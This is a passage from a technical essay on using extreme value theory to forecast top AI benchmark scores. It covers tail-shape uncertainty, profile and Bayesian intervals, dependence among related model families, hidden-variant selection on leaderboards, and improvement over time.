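3. An exceedance passes 95% with probability $(1-0.2\times1.558/0.48)^5 = 0.351^5 = 0.0053$ in the first case, $e^{-1.558/0.40} = 0.0203$ in the second and $(1+0.2\times1.558/0.32)^{-5} = 1.974^{-5} = 0.0334$ in the third.
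4. Multiplying by the exceedance rate of 0.10 gives $p$ for one model, and $1-(1-p)^{100}$ gives the chance for the next hundred.

For a score of 98%, the logit is $\log 49 = 3.892$ and the excess needed is 2.506.

| Shape | Endpoint | Chance that any one model passes 95% | Chance that at least one of the next 100 does | The same for 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 97.8% | 0.053% | 5% | 0 |
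| 0 | none | 0.20% | 18% | 1.9% |
| +0.2 | none | 0.33% | 28% | 8.6% |

With a shape of −0.2, the tail ends at a logit of $1.386+0.48/0.2 = 3.786$, which is a score of 97.8%, so a score of 98% is impossible. With a shape of +0.2, the chance of a 98% score is about one in twelve.

The shape matters much less for scores that are common in the sample. The score that one model in 100 exceeds is 90.7%, 90.9% or 91.1% under the three fits. The score that one in 4,000 exceeds is 95.5%, 97.8% or 99.4%. A model that scores 97.8% fails more than three times as often as one that scores 99.4% (2.2% against 0.6%).

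### How precisely the scores determine the shape

With $k$ exceedances, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape is about

$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

In the example, the standard error of the shape is $1/\sqrt{40} = 0.16$ when the shape is near zero. All three shapes in the table are within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, so 40 scores will often be too few to distinguish them.

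Most leaderboards offer fewer exceedances than that. The top tenth of the 173 entries on the official SWE-bench Verified list gives 17 exceedances and a standard error of 0.24 for the shape parameter. The top twentieth of 5,000 models gives 250 exceedances and a standard error of 0.06, provided the models are independent. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* suggests a minimum of about 20 exceedances for any fit, and Northrop and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 50. The standard errors at those minimums are 0.22 and 0.14, so a sample can satisfy either rule and still be too small to show whether the shape parameter is positive or negative.

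The formula also understates the standard error when the data are incomplete. In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2021) fitted the ages of very old Italians, some of whom were still alive when data collection ended. For the 34 people who had lived past 111, the standard error of the shape was 0.30, where the formula gives 0.18.

The other two estimates are also uncertain. Near a shape of zero, the mean excess has a standard error of $0.40/\sqrt{40} = 0.06$. Lowering or raising the mean excess by that amount, with the shape kept at zero, changes the forecast for 95% from 18% to 9% or 29%, about as much as changing the shape does. The exceedance rate matters less. With 34 or 46 exceedances instead of 40, the forecast is 16% or 21%.

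### Ways to estimate the scale and shape

Maximum likelihood chooses the $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that maximise

$$\ell(\sigma,\xi) = -k\log\sigma-\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the excesses. It works for shapes of either sign and extends easily to more complicated models, such as the two-layer model for scores with sampling error. The standard error above requires a shape greater than −1/2. At or below that value, the slope of the log-likelihood has infinite variance, and the usual normal approximation fails. Belzile and Davison consider this rarely important because estimates below −0.3 are rare in applications. Raw benchmark percentages may be an exception, because the tail with $\alpha = 2$ described earlier has a shape of exactly −1/2, but the problem disappears on the logit scale. The search for the maximum can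 also fail: Asai (2023), in *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions*, notes that it sometimes does not converge when exceedances are few or the shape is negative.

Probability-weighted moments need no search. Let $a_0$ be the mean excess, and let $a_1$ be the average of each excess multiplied by the share of excesses larger than it. The estimates are

$$\hat\xi = 2-\frac{a_0}{a_0-2a_1}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{2a_0a_1}{a_0-2a_1}.$$

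In the example $a_0$ is 0.40, and the shapes −0.2, 0 and +0.2 correspond to values of $a_1$ of 0.109, 0.100 and 0.089. Starting from a shape of 0, a change of about a tenth in $a_1$ is therefore enough to produce either a tail that ends at 97.8% or a heavy one. The usual standard errors for this method require a shape below 1/2, which is not a problem for logits but could be for odds. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a classic comparison by Hosking and Wallis, in which the method was more precise than maximum likelihood in small samples for shapes between 0 and 0.4. One drawback is that the fitted endpoint can fall below the best score already observed.

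A penalised fit adds a term to $\ell$ that becomes more negative as the shape moves away from plausible values. This prevents the extreme estimates that small samples sometimes produce. A Bayesian fit puts the same information into a prior distribution on the shape and scale. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution, which measures how plausible each shape and scale pair is given the scores. The penalised estimate is the peak of such a posterior.

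### Small samples make the tail look too short

Maximum likelihood estimates of the shape tend to be too low when exceedances are few, even if the tail is exactly generalised Pareto. Belzile and Davison simulated 13,000 samples of each size from 20 to 50. The errors in the shape were strongly skewed towards negative values, and their median moved closer to zero as the samples grew. Estimates of the scale were too high, which partly offset the low shape estimates, but extrapolation far into the tail still underestimated extreme values. In another simulation, they estimated the expected maximum of 9,000 values from the top 20, 40 or 60 of 1,800, and the maximum likelihood estimates were too low in all three cases. A benchmark forecast from 40 exceedances is therefore more likely to understate the chance of a very high score than to overstate it, if nothing else is wrong.

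Removing bias from the shape estimate does not by itself make a forecast accurate. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (McRobie, 2018) uses the logarithms of gaps between observations to construct shape estimates that are exactly unbiased for as few as three exceedances, but these estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. In simulations with 3 to 20 observations, a strongly biased estimator usually had a slightly smaller typical error. An unbiased shape estimate also does not give an unbiased probability, because the forecast is a nonlinear function of the shape.

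### Profile-likelihood intervals

The most familiar confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for a forecast from a few exceedances. The interval is symmetric, but much higher values of the target are often nearly as consistent with the data as the estimate, while much lower ones are not. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the upper limit of such an interval was too low about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Computing the interval on a logarithmic scale reduced this only to 20–30%.

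A profile-likelihood interval reflects the asymmetry of the uncertainty in $p(x)$. For each candidate value of $p(x)$, the forecaster finds the scale and shape that best fit the excesses among all pairs giving that value, and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The formula that converts $p(x)$ to a chance for the next hundred models also converts the interval's limits.

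The difference is large for rainfall at Maiquetía in Venezuela. Belzile and Davison used 142 daily totals above 27 mm, recorded up to 1998, to estimate the median of the largest daily total in fifty years as 148 mm. The profile interval, 109 to 247 mm, extends 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it. In December 1999 the station recorded 410 mm in one day. The interval is for the median rather than the next maximum, so this record does not contradict it, but anyone who read it as a range for future rain would have been badly misled.

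Profile intervals also have a weakness when there are few exceedances. They usually contain the true value about as often as they should, but the misses are unbalanced, and the upper limit can be too low more than twice as often as intended. A higher-order correction that Belzile and Davison test largely fixes this with 60 exceedances, but it makes the intervals about 1.25 times as wide. With 20 exceedances, the corrected intervals are 1.75 to 2 times as wide and tend to contain the true value more often than they should.

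### Why a single best estimate misleads

An interval says how poorly the data determine a probability, but a forecaster often has to give one number. Putting the best estimates of the scale and shape into the formula, called the plug-in method, ignores the fact that they may be wrong. A predictive distribution averages over the possibilities instead:

$$P(\text{at least one of } m \text{ exceeds } x \mid \text{data}) = 1-\int \big(1-p_\theta(x)\big)^m\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta,$$

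where $\theta$ stands for the exceedance rate, scale and shape, and $\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})$ is their posterior distribution. The power $m$ belongs inside the integral because all the new models share the same unknown tail.

A small grid is enough to see the effect in the example. Let the shape be −0.2, 0 or +0.2 with weights of 31.25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, which give it a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.16. Let the mean excess be 0.32, 0.40 or 0.48 with the same weights. Near a shape of zero the errors in these two estimates are almost uncorrelated, so the weights can be multiplied. The averages of the nine forecasts, with the exceedance rate held at 0.10, are:

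| Score | Plug-in forecast with shape 0 | Average of the nine forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 18% | 19% |
| 98% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The two methods agree at 95%. At 99%, the average is nearly five times the plug-in forecast, because heavier-tailed fits raise the probability far more than lighter-tailed fits can lower it.

Simulations confirm that plug-in forecasts miss extremes too often. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, fitted the distribution for block maxima to 50 simulated annual values. New values exceeded the estimated 200-year levels more than twice as often as they should have. Priors chosen to make stated probabilities match actual frequencies greatly reduced this error, including for the generalised Pareto. Northrop and colleagues repeatedly drew a sample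 of 500 values and a future maximum, then checked where the maximum fell in the forecast distribution. Too many maxima fell in the top and bottom tenths of the plug-in forecasts, showing that those forecasts were too narrow. The Bayesian forecasts came much closer to the right frequencies.

Padoan and Rizzelli prove that plug-in and Bayesian predictive distributions both approach the true one as the number of exceedances grows, so the choice between them matters mainly in small samples and far from the data. They analyse summer temperatures in Milan, treating 169 daily maxima above 34 °C as independent. For a future day above 34 °C, the 95% intervals are nearly identical, at 34.1–37.5 °C for maximum likelihood and 34.1–37.6 °C for the Bayesian method. They then raise the threshold three-quarters of the way to the distribution's upper endpoint. For a day above this new threshold, the plug-in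 interval is 37.6–38.4 °C and the Bayesian one is 37.4–41.6 °C. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the endpoint, for which the maximum likelihood estimate is 38.8 °C and the posterior range is 38.4 to 42.5 °C.

### What a prior on the shape adds and presupposes

A prior on the shape can outweigh the data when exceedances are few. When the shape is near zero, an estimate from $k$ exceedances has a variance of about $1/k$, so a normal prior with standard deviation $s$ carries as much information as $1/s^2$ exceedances. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to 100 exceedances. If 40 observed exceedances give an estimate of +0.2, the combined estimate is $(40\times0.2+100\times0)/140 = 0.06$, with most of the weight on the prior.

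A vague prior can still produce absurd forecasts when few observations exceed the threshold. Northrop and colleagues analysed 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico with a prior meant to carry little information. Above a threshold that 16 storms exceeded, the posterior gave a 20% chance that the shape was greater than 1/2. Even with about 79 exceedances, the median forecast for the highest sea state in 10,000 years was 56.7 metres, compared with 20.6 metres for the highest ever measured in any ocean. They then tried a prior that peaks at zero and gives shapes above 1/2 a 10% chance, based on oceanographers' judgement of plausible wave heights. This removed the absurd forecasts at high thresholds and changed little at a lower threshold with more data. At the highest threshold, the posterior was only slightly narrower than the prior, so the result depended mostly on the oceanographers' judgement.

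The obvious source of a prior for a benchmark's tail shape is the tail shapes of other benchmarks. This assumes that the new benchmark resembles the old ones and that all the fits use the same score scale. For example, a prior centred on zero makes sense for logits but not for raw percentages.

Ruling out positive shapes is justified in the limit for raw percentages but is a stronger assumption for logits. Northrop and colleagues warn that engineers who assume a negative shape, which gives waves a maximum height, may underestimate rare events. In the grid above, dropping the shape of +0.2 lowers the forecast for 98% from 3.8% to 1.4%.

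### How far beyond the data the forecast can go

Suppose that one exceedance in $r$ passes the target, and let $t = \log r$. For a tail with shape near zero, the standard error of the logarithm of that chance is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2t^2-t^3+t^4/4}{k}}.$$

The table converts this into the factor by which being off by one standard error multiplies or divides the probability. The largest factors are rough.

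| Share of exceedances that pass the target | 17 exceedances | 40 exceedances | 250 exceedances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 18 | 3.2 |

With $k$ exceedances in the sample, a target that one exceedance in $2k$ passes is a score that one model is expected to pass among twice as many models as the sample contains. At this target, the factor is about 3 for 17 or 40 exceedances and 2.5 for 250. The target is a reasonable limit for a forecast that has to be right to within a factor of about three. In the example, it corresponds to one model in 800, or a score of 95.8%.

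The limit is tighter on a scale where the shape is negative. In Padoan and Rizzelli's theory, the relative error in a tail probability grows with the logarithm of $r$ when the shape is positive, with the square of that logarithm when the shape is zero, and with a power of $r$ when the shape is negative.

These factors cover only sampling error. The tail is only approximately generalised Pareto at any threshold a forecaster can use, and Belzile and Davison point out that this makes extrapolation far beyond the data inevitably biased. Adding more models from the same range of scores reduces the sampling error but does not show whether the tail keeps the same form at higher scores.

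In the 400-model example, if the shape is zero, about one exceedance in 49 passes a score of 95%, and the factor is 2.3. The forecast chance that at least one of the next hundred models passes 95% is 19%, with an approximate 95% interval from 4% to 66%. The interval is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so its upper limit is probably too low. This forecast is usable but imprecise. About one exceedance in 525 passes a score of 98%, where the factor is about 10 and the same formula gives an interval from practically zero to more than 80%. Forty exceedances are too few to forecast that score, so a forecast would need a prior or a larger sample.

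## Allowing for models that are related to one another

The interval from 4% to 66% assumes that the 40 exceedances are independent. On a real leaderboard, several of them probably come from fine-tunes of one base model, and all of them come from models that answered the same questions.

Related models have similar true abilities because they share an origin. If a base model is unusually strong, most of the models built on it will be strong too, so a forecaster needs more model families to reduce the uncertainty from shared origins. Models tested on the same items also have similar sampling errors, because an easy set of items raises every model's score. Reducing this uncertainty requires more test items.

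Weak dependence leaves the fitted tail roughly right, because each exceedance still comes from the same distribution, but it makes the usual intervals too narrow. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence*, gives the size of this effect for a time series in which each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus a fresh random part. If the tail is a power law with shape $\xi$, the dependence multiplies the variance of a standard shape estimate by

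$$\frac{1+\varphi^{1/\xi}}{1-\varphi^{1/\xi}}.$$

For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\xi = 0.5$ the factor is 4.6, so an interval that ignores the dependence is less than half as wide as it should be.

Dependence also changes the forecast itself when we are predicting the best score among the next $m$ models. Related models tend to reach or miss a high score together, so a hundred of them provide fewer independent chances of reaching it than a hundred unrelated models.

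### The extremal index

The extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how many chances are lost. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one model scores at most $x$, then for high scores

$$P\big(\max(X_1,\dots,X_m)\le x\big)\approx F(x)^{m\theta}.$$

The best of $m$ related models therefore behaves like the best of $\theta m$ independent ones. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain that $\theta$ is the reciprocal of the average cluster size, where a cluster is a group of exceedances that occur together. For example, if each value in a series is the largest of three consecutive independent draws, exceedances typically come in threes and $\theta = 1/3$. For AI models, a cluster is the set of models in one family that pass the score.

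In the 400-model example with a shape of zero on the logit scale, the next hundred models give:

| Extremal index | Equivalent number of independent models | Chance that at least one passes 95% | Median best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 18% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10% | 89.8% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4% | 86.0% |

The expected number of models above 95% is 0.2 in every row. When the index is low, such models are more likely to appear several to a batch, and more batches contain none.

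The classical theory deals with observations in time order, but families of models have no such order. Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, extends the theory to groups without an order. Lebedev also proves that any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale leaves the extremal index unchanged, so it is the same for percentages, logits and odds.

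One of Lebedev's examples is a population whose members inherit part of their score from a parent, much as a fine-tune inherits from its base model. If the scores are normal and the correlation between relatives shrinks with each generation since their common ancestor, $\theta = 1$, so the dependence has no effect on the maximum in the limit. If the scores have a power-law tail with shape $\xi$, each is $a$ times the parent's plus a fresh part, and each parent has $\mu$ offspring on average, then

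$$\theta = \frac{1-a^{1/\xi}}{1-a^{1/\xi}/\mu}.$$

With $a = 0.7$ and two offspring per parent, the index is 0.86 for a shape parameter of 0.25 and 0.68 for a shape parameter of 0.5. In a heavy-tailed population, a very high score usually comes from one large jump, which descendants partly inherit. In a normally distributed population, such a score requires several moderate advantages at once, and relatives seldom share all of them.

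At the levels a forecaster works with, the index for normal scores is still well below its limit of 1. Suppose models come in families of five, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.7 within each family. Families with at least one model in the top tenth have 2.1 there on average, so the index is 0.48. At a score that one model in 500 passes, the average falls to 1.3 and the index rises to 0.74. An index of 0.74 would lower the chance of a 95% score in the example from 18% to 14%. An index estimated at the threshold can therefore be too low for the target score, but only if the dependence weakens at higher scores.

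### How many independent tries 27 variants are worth

Private testing of variants, which lets a developer publish the best of many attempts, raises a similar question about sampling errors. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead over a competitor stops being statistically convincing. In their model, variant $v$ has the score

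$$S_v = \mu_v + \sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z + \sqrt{\rho_w-\rho_b}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\,\varepsilon_v,$$

where $\mu_v$ is its true score and $Z$, $F$ and $\varepsilon_v$ are independent standard normal errors. $Z$ is the luck of the items that all models share, $F$ is luck shared within the family, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the variant's own. Two variants in a family have correlation $\rho_w$, and a variant and its competitor have correlation $\rho_b$. All this variation comes from the choice of test items, so $\rho_w$ measures how similar the variants' sampling errors are, and not how similar their abilities are.

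The competitor's lucky or unlucky draw affects every comparison with it, and $Z$ cancels because both sides share it. Yang and Chen then find the lead, in standard errors, that the best of $k$ variants would exceed only 5% of the time if none were truly better than the competitor. For a single variant it is 1.64. For 27 variants, the number that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and $\rho_b = 0.5$, they obtain:

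| Correlation within the family | Lead required | Equivalent number of independent tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

The answer thus ranges from about 5 to 19 tries. An outsider can't measure the correlation in a family that the developer keeps private, but public families are a rough substitute. In twelve of them, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

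Even with full data, the correlation is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested them on 14,042 items from MMLU and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation over all the pooled items was 0.90. But the kind of leaderboard they audit gives each benchmark equal weight, and the correlation for that average was only 0.46. GSM8K had under 9% of the items, which made its score noisier, so it accounted for 91% of the average's sampling variance. The variants' errors had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Pooling gives most weight to MMLU and also counts the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks as agreement between the variants.

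The lower figure assumes that a new version of the test would draw new items within each benchmark. When Yang and Chen instead redrew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, MMLU accounted for most of the variance and the correlation rose to 0.92. A forecaster therefore has to decide which parts of the test could have been different before estimating how correlated the errors are.

Yang and Chen also audited the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Of 394 claims that a model beats the next one down from another developer, 391 lacked statistical support even before correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which would remain statistically supported with up to 17 hidden variants if the correlation were at least 0.56, but with 27 only if it were at least 0.69. When they also allowed for selection in their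 estimates of the competitor correlation and the standard error, the correlation required for 27 variants rose to 0.85.

These results don't rule out fitting a tail, because the fit doesn't need the exact order of neighbouring models. But they make it risky to infer the tail's shape from small gaps among the top scores.

### Errors that models from different developers share

Recent evidence suggests that sorting models into families by developer would not deal with most of the dependence, because models from different families also tend to fail on the same items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how strong this tendency is between pairs of models. For 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

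Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and wrong answer keys could account for some of the failures, but the result suggests that the whole group shares weaknesses that pairwise correlations understate.

Models share errors on other kinds of task too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about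 7 points more often if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, so the models in the tail may share more errors than the rest.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses such correlations as an effective number of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For $k$ models with an average correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

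$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6.

Because of this ceiling, an error common to all models doesn't average out. For a model with a true score of 90% on 500 items, the sampling error is 1.3 points. Yang and Chen estimate a correlation of about 0.5 between developers' scores on their leaderboard. If half the variance of the sampling error here is also common to all models, the common error has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, or about 0.1 on the logit scale. In the 400-model example, with a mean excess of 0.40, a shift of 0.1 changes the forecast for 95% from 18% to 15% or 23%, depending on its direction. The uncertainty from this common error would be the same with 4,000 models.

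Models that take the same test share any error caused by its items being unusually easy or hard. A forecast of published scores on that test needs no correction for this error, because future models will face the same items. A forecast of true ability, or of scores on a refreshed version of the test, has to include it.

### The effective number of exceedances

Kohli's formula also roughly estimates how much information related exceedances carry about the tail. Suppose the 40 exceedances come from eight unrelated families with five each, and excesses in the same family have a correlation of 0.7. Each family then counts as $5/(1+4\times0.7) = 1.3$ independent exceedances, and the effective number of exceedances is 10.5. When the shape is near zero, its standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.31. The interval for the chance of a 95% score, previously 4% to 66%, widens to about 1% to 99%.

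The exceedance rate also becomes less certain. If the number of independent exceedances follows a Poisson distribution, a count of 40 has a standard deviation of 6.3. If the exceedances instead come in families of five, and the number of families follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is $5\sqrt{8} \approx 14$.

The effective number falls further when families differ in size. If one family supplies 20 of the 40 exceedances and the other 20 are unrelated, a fit that weights every exceedance equally has an effective number of 5.2, by the same reasoning. Keeping only one model from the large family would leave 21 independent exceedances, so the forecaster does better here by discarding the other 19.

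The calculation is rough because the formula is exact for an average, but the shape depends heavily on the few largest excesses. The correlation of 0.7 is also an assumption. Yang and Chen's figures describe sampling errors, so they don't provide this correlation, and an estimate from eight families would be very imprecise.

A forecaster also should not use this effective number to predict the best score among the next models. By Kohli's formula, 27 variants with a correlation of 0.71 count as only 1.4 independent ones for estimating an average, but Yang and Chen's table shows that they count as 9.2 for producing a high maximum. The number is larger for the maximum because part of each variant's score varies independently, so each variant adds another chance of a high score.

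### Keeping the best model in each family

The simplest remedy is to keep only the highest score in each family and fit the tail to those scores. Hydrologists call this declustering, and they usually end a cluster after a fixed number of consecutive observations below the threshold. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023) warns that too small a number leaves the cluster maxima dependent on one another, too large a number wastes data, and the estimates are sensitive to the choice. For AI models, the forecaster must instead decide whether to define a family by base model, developer or shared training data.

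Researchers disagree about whether declustering is necessary. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) warns that fits to all exceedances can be seriously biased, and recommends estimates from cluster peaks even though they are more uncertain. Drees accepts fits to all exceedances if the intervals allow for the dependence, and considers declustering most suitable for short, clearly separate clusters such as storms. Drees's argument relies on large samples, so it gives only limited support for fitting all exceedances when there are just eight families.

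Declustering leaves only eight exceedances here, well below the suggested minimum of 20, and gives a standard error of 0.35 for the shape parameter. It also changes the population from models to the best model in each family. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) notes that, after declustering, the analyst must estimate the exceedance rate from the number of clusters.

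A forecast fitted to the best model in each family can be badly distorted if it still uses the rate at which individual models, rather than families, exceed the threshold. Suppose the best models from eight families have a mean excess of 0.50 on the logit scale, with a shape of zero. Each such model passes 95% with probability $e^{-1.558/0.50} = 4.4\%$, where 1.558 is the distance from the threshold to 95% on the logit scale. The next hundred models should include about two families above the threshold, which gives an 8% chance that at least one model passes. A forecaster who kept the old rate of ten exceedances per hundred models would get 36%. The 8% figure still assumes that future families are about as large as past ones, because the best model in a larger family tends to score higher.

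### Resampling whole families

Another remedy keeps all 40 exceedances in the fit and corrects only the intervals:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, including those with no exceedances, until there are as many as in the original data. Each family brings all its models.
2. Estimate the exceedance rate, scale and shape again, and recalculate the forecast.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the interval from the spread of the forecasts.

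If results for individual items are available, the forecaster can also redraw the items in each round, using the same draw for every model. The intervals then include the errors that all models share.

This method doesn't require a value for the correlation within families, but it needs many families to work well. A typical resample contains only about five of the eight families that have exceedances, so the intervals are unreliable and may still be too narrow. The method also doesn't correct the chance that at least one of the next models passes a score. To correct it, the forecaster has to simulate whole families of future models or include the extremal index, $\theta$. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008) takes the second approach for floods, fitting every exceedance and including $\theta$ in the formula for return levels.

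### Modelling the family effect

The forecaster can also describe the differences between families explicitly. Suppose excesses within a family are exponential, but some families have a longer tail than others. Let $\Lambda$ be a family's rate, so that its mean excess is $1/\Lambda$. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard model for positive quantities) with mean $1/\sigma$ and variance $\xi/\sigma^2$, the excesses of all families together satisfy

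$$P(Y>y) = E\big[e^{-\Lambda y}\big] = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

which is a generalised Pareto tail with a positive shape. A shape of +0.2 requires the rates to vary by about 45% between families. A heavy tail across the whole leaderboard can therefore arise even if no single family has one. The forecast then depends on where the next models come from, because further fine-tunes of a known family follow that family's exponential tail, while models from a new family follow the heavier one.

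Such a model uses all the data and can forecast known and new families separately, but it requires an assumption about how dependence behaves at scores that no AI model has reached. A normal family effect implies that the dependence fades at those scores, whereas one inherited breakthrough could raise a whole family's scores at once. Eight families are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. Drees warns that, in time series, departures from the assumed dependence can ruin this kind of estimate even when they are too small for tests to detect.

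With so few families, it is safer to fit all the exceedances, resample families to get the interval, and report the forecast for more than one extremal index. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* estimates the index by dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances, which here gives $8/40 = 0.2$. The chance that at least one of the next hundred models passes 95% is 4% if the dependence is as strong there as at the threshold, and 18% if it has disappeared by then.

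## Allowing for models that improve over time

The forecasts so far, for both related and unrelated models, assume that the next hundred models will be drawn from the same population as the first 400. A forecast with a fixed tail applies if developers keep releasing models of the same quality. Next year's models will come from a different population, because developers will have more computing power and better training methods.

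If the whole distribution in the 400-model example moves up by 0.5 on the logit scale, the score that one model in ten exceeds rises from 80% to 86.8%. The excess over this threshold needed to reach 95% falls from 1.558 to 1.058. With a shape of 0, each model then exceeds 95% with probability $0.10 \times e^{-1.058/0.40} = 0.0071$, and the chance that at least one of a hundred does so rises from 18% to 51%.

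| Shape | 95%, no drift | 95%, shift of 0.5 | 98%, no drift | 98%, shift of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 5% | 42% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 18% | 51% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| +0.2 | 28% | 55% | 8.6% | 16% |

For a score of 95%, the shift matters more than the shape. For 98%, further from the data, the shape still matters more.

A shift of 0.5 logits is not extreme. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose by 2.1 logits between February and September 2026, though the comparison spans two protocols. A record can rise faster than the rest of the distribution, but a shift of 0.5 is only about a quarter of that rise.

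### What past records show

If models were draws from a fixed population, new records would quickly become rare. A record at the 90th percentile takes about ten more draws to beat. The new record is on average at the 95th percentile, so the next takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that under constant sampling the waiting time grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. But in machine learning benchmarks and video game speedruns, they found that the gaps between records stayed constant or lengthened slowly.

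SWE-bench Verified shows the same thing. Among 173 independent draws from one distribution, the record should rise fewer than five times on average after the first draw. The benchmark's actual record rose 13 times in 2025 alone.

Records can be frequent because developers release models faster, even if the distribution of scores hasn't changed. Exponential growth in the number of attempts would also keep the gaps between records constant. Erdil and Sevilla object that this explanation has little content, because one can fit any series of records by freely varying both the distribution and the rate of attempts. Distinguishing a change in the distribution from a change in the rate requires the scores of all models, including those that set no record.

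Erdil and Sevilla also tried to forecast records. They collected 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, with data ending in November 2021, and modelled the size of the $t$-th improvement on benchmark $c$, measured in logits of the error rate, as

$$\log(\text{improvement}_{c,t}) = \alpha_c + \beta_c \log t + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficients come from distributions shared by all benchmarks, which helps because even the longest series had only 13 improvements. On average $\beta$ was −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter the size of the first. The fit left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, which the model then predicted. Compared with predicting no change, the model cut the mean $L^2$ error, which gives large misses extra weight, from 24.0% to 16.9%.

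That baseline is weak because every test case was an improvement, so "no change" was always wrong. The test measures how well the model predicts the size of an improvement, but not how well it predicts when the next one will come. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla also forecast timing, and their error for the record eight weeks ahead was 3.2%, compared with 4.0% for predicting no change.

Erdil and Sevilla also concluded that machine learning benchmarks were "far from saturation". In their model, improvements that shrink faster than $1/t$ add up to a finite total and leave some error that never goes away. With $\beta$ near −0.5, the total is unlimited, and they saw no sign of a slowdown. They were right about the pace of progress, but benchmarks did not stay far from saturation for long. Zhang and colleagues found that all six benchmarks on the older Hugging Face leaderboard had saturated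 by the third of four periods, and SWE-bench Verified has since saturated too. These benchmarks are mostly newer than the ones in the 2021 data, so this is not a direct test of the conclusion. Erdil and Sevilla did expect progress to slow near the lowest achievable error, but few benchmarks in their data had reached that point.

Their model allows for surprisingly large improvements. They estimate that an improvement more than ten times the recent size should occur at most about one time in fifty.

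### Drift that the fit does not reveal

A sample collected over time already contains some drift. Suppose the 400 models arrived in four batches of 100, each 0.25 logits better than the one before, and 3, 6, 11 and 20 of them exceeded 80%. The total is 40, as before. With a shape of 0, the excesses in every batch have the same exponential distribution with mean 0.40, so the pooled excesses do too. Mean-excess plots, stability plots and goodness-of-fit tests would all look fine, while the forecast for the next hundred models would be badly wrong:

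| Exceedance rate used for the next 100 models | Chance that at least one passes 95% |
| --- | --- |
| Average of all four batches, 10% | 18% |
| Last batch, 20% | 33% |
| Trend continued for one more batch, 38% | 54% |

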